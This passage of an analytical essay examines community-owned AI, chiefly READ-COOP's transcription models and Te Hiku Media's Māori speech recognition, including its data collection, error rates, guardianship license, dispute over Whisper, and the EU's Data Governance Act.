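Members vote on the cooperative's statutes, policies and finances, and advise on prices and new features. They also shape the models directly by supplying transcripts. One model for Dutch documents was trained on 18 million words, with contributions from Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive. Users can also train their own models. For example, an archive that wants to preserve a scribe's original spelling can correct a set of pages to match that spelling and train a model on them.

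READ-COOP's members own the organizer, unlike the data holders in the earlier cases. Even so, a member who leaves can take its documents and transcripts but not the models, which work only on READ-COOP's servers. The cooperative keeps the models closed because larger AI companies could otherwise copy its main source of income. In a survey of 34 members, one complained about not owning the model data and wanted to know whether the cooperative put national archives ahead of small museums. Shared ownership does not determine which members take priority, so they would have to decide that by voting or bargaining with one another.

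### How Te Hiku Media built speech recognition

Five tribes collectively own Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It isn't a cooperative, but it controls its models, and its staff make the technical decisions. It wanted to transcribe its archive of Māori-language recordings so that learners could follow the speech of elders, some of them born in the nineteenth century.

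Few people spoke the language well enough to transcribe the recordings, so in the project's first campaign Te Hiku asked people to read prepared sentences aloud and offered $5,000 to the group that submitted the most. The Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the new recordings while the speakers kept ownership. It used them to adapt an open-source model from Mozilla, and the first version was 86% accurate.

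The training data later grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, according to Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*. Over the same period, the model's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. This rate is

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. By 2026, accuracy had reached 92% for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes it with English, as Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports.

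At Te Hiku, three or four engineers and two or three language specialists study a model's results together before its release, and the specialists can hold the model back. They held back one version even though it had a lower error rate than its predecessor and was better at following conversations between several speakers.

The new model had trouble with a regional accent. In the far north, native speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakamua", meaning forward, sounds like "hakamua". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly, but the new one sometimes wrote "haka mua", which makes no sense. In a 20-word sentence, that counts as one wrong word and one extra word, which adds 10 percentage points to the sentence's error rate. Across the test, however, improvements elsewhere outweighed these mistakes.

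The model had also begun to confuse "ko" and "kua", two words that can open a sentence. The specialists were willing to release a model with that fault, since either word could be grammatical, but not one that failed to represent the speech of the tribes that own Te Hiku.

The team suspected that 930 hours of added English recordings had caused the problem by teaching the model to write every "h" sound as "h". The team then added about 90 hours of Māori speech with many regional accents and over 500 hours of artificial recordings that switched between the two languages. The spelling recovered and the overall error rate improved further.

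Te Hiku sided with specialists who rejected the version of its model with the better average score. This is the best evidence so far of a community deciding what counts as a good model. A contest like Teutonic's, which compares average scores, would have accepted that version. Te Hiku could overrule the score because it chose the data, ran the training, designed the test and decided when to release the model.

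It did all this with centralized training. READ-COOP also stores its members' data centrally. In both cases the data holders, or an organization that answers to them, own the central organizer, so they didn't need to keep their data away from it.

The 2,500 people who recorded sentences for Te Hiku did not vote on the model, though, and not all Māori agree with the project. Taiuru argues in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?* that voice recognition of the language is a form of colonization and commercialization whether or not Māori build it. Someone with that view could decline to record sentences but could not stop Te Hiku from using other people's recordings.

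### What Te Hiku refused to sell

Te Hiku's license is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Anyone who uses the data must respect Māori values, use it only in ways the speakers agreed to, and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. ITU News' *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages* adds that the license forbids uses that involve surveillance, discrimination or human rights violations.

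Te Hiku has turned down several companies that wanted to commercialize its data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, said it was "up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori" (Chandran, 2023, *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*). Te Hiku has also stopped working with data scientists who Jones thought only wanted access to the recordings.

The refusals did not keep te reo out of other companies' models. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of web audio, including 1,381 hours of te reo. That was more than four times what Te Hiku had gathered in its ten-day campaign, though only 0.2% of Whisper's training data.

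Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), who work for Te Hiku, asked in their response, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, who had given OpenAI the recordings and who had given it the right to build a model from them and release it for others to use. The programmer Willison (2023) shared this passage under the same title. OpenAI did not respond when Chandran asked for comment.

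Jones has also criticized the quality of such models. The NZ Herald (2024) reported his complaint that Google and OpenAI don't involve proficient Māori speakers in making their tools, and described Te Hiku's 92% accuracy as the best in the world. A fair ranking would require testing all the systems on the same recordings, including regional speech. But Te Hiku has people who can notice when a model mishandles a local accent and have the authority to delay its release.

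Other holders of Māori recordings have begun to set terms too. In 2024, RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, published conditions for using recordings in Te Hiku's work. RNZ ruled out financial gain and any use beyond what had been agreed, and called for a review of whether the tools had improved at handling dialects and old names. Te Taka Keegan, a university researcher, decided not to release a Māori voice model publicly and is discussing placing it under the guardianship of three tribes.

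### What full ownership costs

Te Hiku needed substantial outside support to control its own process. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, lists $15 million in funding. The Ka Hao Fund, a New Zealand government program, paid for the campaign to collect recordings, and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, helped build the first transcription tool, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Te Hiku bought its main computer at half price and now relies on software from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

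For that money, Te Hiku got a model that does one job, in te reo and English. Whisper was trained on 136 times as much data as Te Hiku's 5,000 hours, covering many languages. Te Hiku's tools also reach people mainly through its own platform and a few partners. Jones and Mahelona expect that putting te reo on every phone will eventually require working with large technology companies, and they wrote the license partly to prepare for this. In 2022, no organization other than Te Hiku had used the license, and it was unclear how well a court would enforce it.

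Smaller communities may find the approach harder to copy. The Māori are a fairly large Indigenous people, and their language uses an alphabet much like that of English, so Te Hiku could adapt existing English-language technology. The language of the Makah, on the Pacific coast of North America, has only about a dozen speakers left, and a single Makah word can express a whole English sentence. Starting with data from a related language can reduce the work. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from Te Hiku's data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local recordings.

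Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that te reo has almost no commercial market, which gave large companies little reason to compete for it early on. This probably helped Te Hiku. A community that speaks a more profitable language might find that a company has already built a good enough model and signed up most of the speakers.

### The EU's Data Governance Act

European lawmakers have tried to make it easier for cooperatives to bargain. The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, recognizes data cooperatives as one kind of intermediary between people and organizations that want their data. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* describes the reasoning behind the original proposal. A patient dealing alone with a hospital or drug company usually has to accept or reject its terms as a whole, and may not understand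 them. A cooperative could negotiate the terms before its members consent, and give members a way to discuss how the data should be used.

That comes close to giving members a say in a model's objective. But the Act recognizes a cooperative's role in negotiating and doesn't require anyone to negotiate with it. A developer that dislikes a cooperative's conditions can look for data elsewhere. Terras and colleagues cite critics who think the Act mentions cooperatives only in passing and misses an opportunity to support shared control of data.

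In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would move the Act's rules into another law, the Data Act, and make registration voluntary for data intermediaries. This could save a small cooperative some paperwork, but would not give its members a vote on how a developer trains a model.

### Why the record is modest

Funding explains much of the difference between these organizations. READ-COOP and Te Hiku had millions in public or outside money before they could support their own models, while Driver's Seat named funding as one of its main problems. Terras and colleagues think raising start-up money is the biggest obstacle for cooperatives that want to develop AI, since investors who expect a large payout have little reason to back a business they can't sell. But Terras and colleagues also cite research in which 80% of cooperatives survived their first five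 years, compared with 44% of companies.

Survival doesn't bring influence over models by itself, however. MIDATA has lasted more than a decade, apparently without choosing a model's purpose.

Size matters most when a cooperative bargains with an outside organizer. Driver's Seat had too few drivers to pressure Uber, and Salus Coop, with 46 members, was too small to pressure a drug company. READ-COOP and Te Hiku had data that was scarce in their fields, which is one condition for leverage, but they used it mainly to build their own models. Even scarce data gives limited leverage, since OpenAI found over a thousand hours of te reo without Te Hiku's help.

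A law requiring OpenAI to get permission to train on those recordings might have helped, because Māori organizations could then have asked for something in return, such as a role in testing Whisper. But weak law can't explain why members have so little say over training within their own cooperatives, since nothing in the law stops a cooperative from holding a vote on what a model should learn.

More likely, most of these projects lacked a vote on training because they had no model to vote on. MIDATA, Salus Coop and TRANSFER set out to control access to data or artworks, so that is what their votes and licenses cover. Adding a vote on training would achieve little unless the cooperative ran the training itself or had a contract that bound whoever did. That takes money, so the missing vote is partly a funding problem.

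Even a well-funded cooperative would find a chatbot harder to govern than a transcription service. Terras and colleagues note that cooperatives have generally succeeded where their members wanted much the same thing and no business supplied it. Archives mostly agree on what a correct transcript looks like, and Te Hiku's specialists agreed that "haka mua" was wrong. Twenty language communities that owned a chatbot together could control every stage of its training and still disagree about whether it should be frank or tactful.
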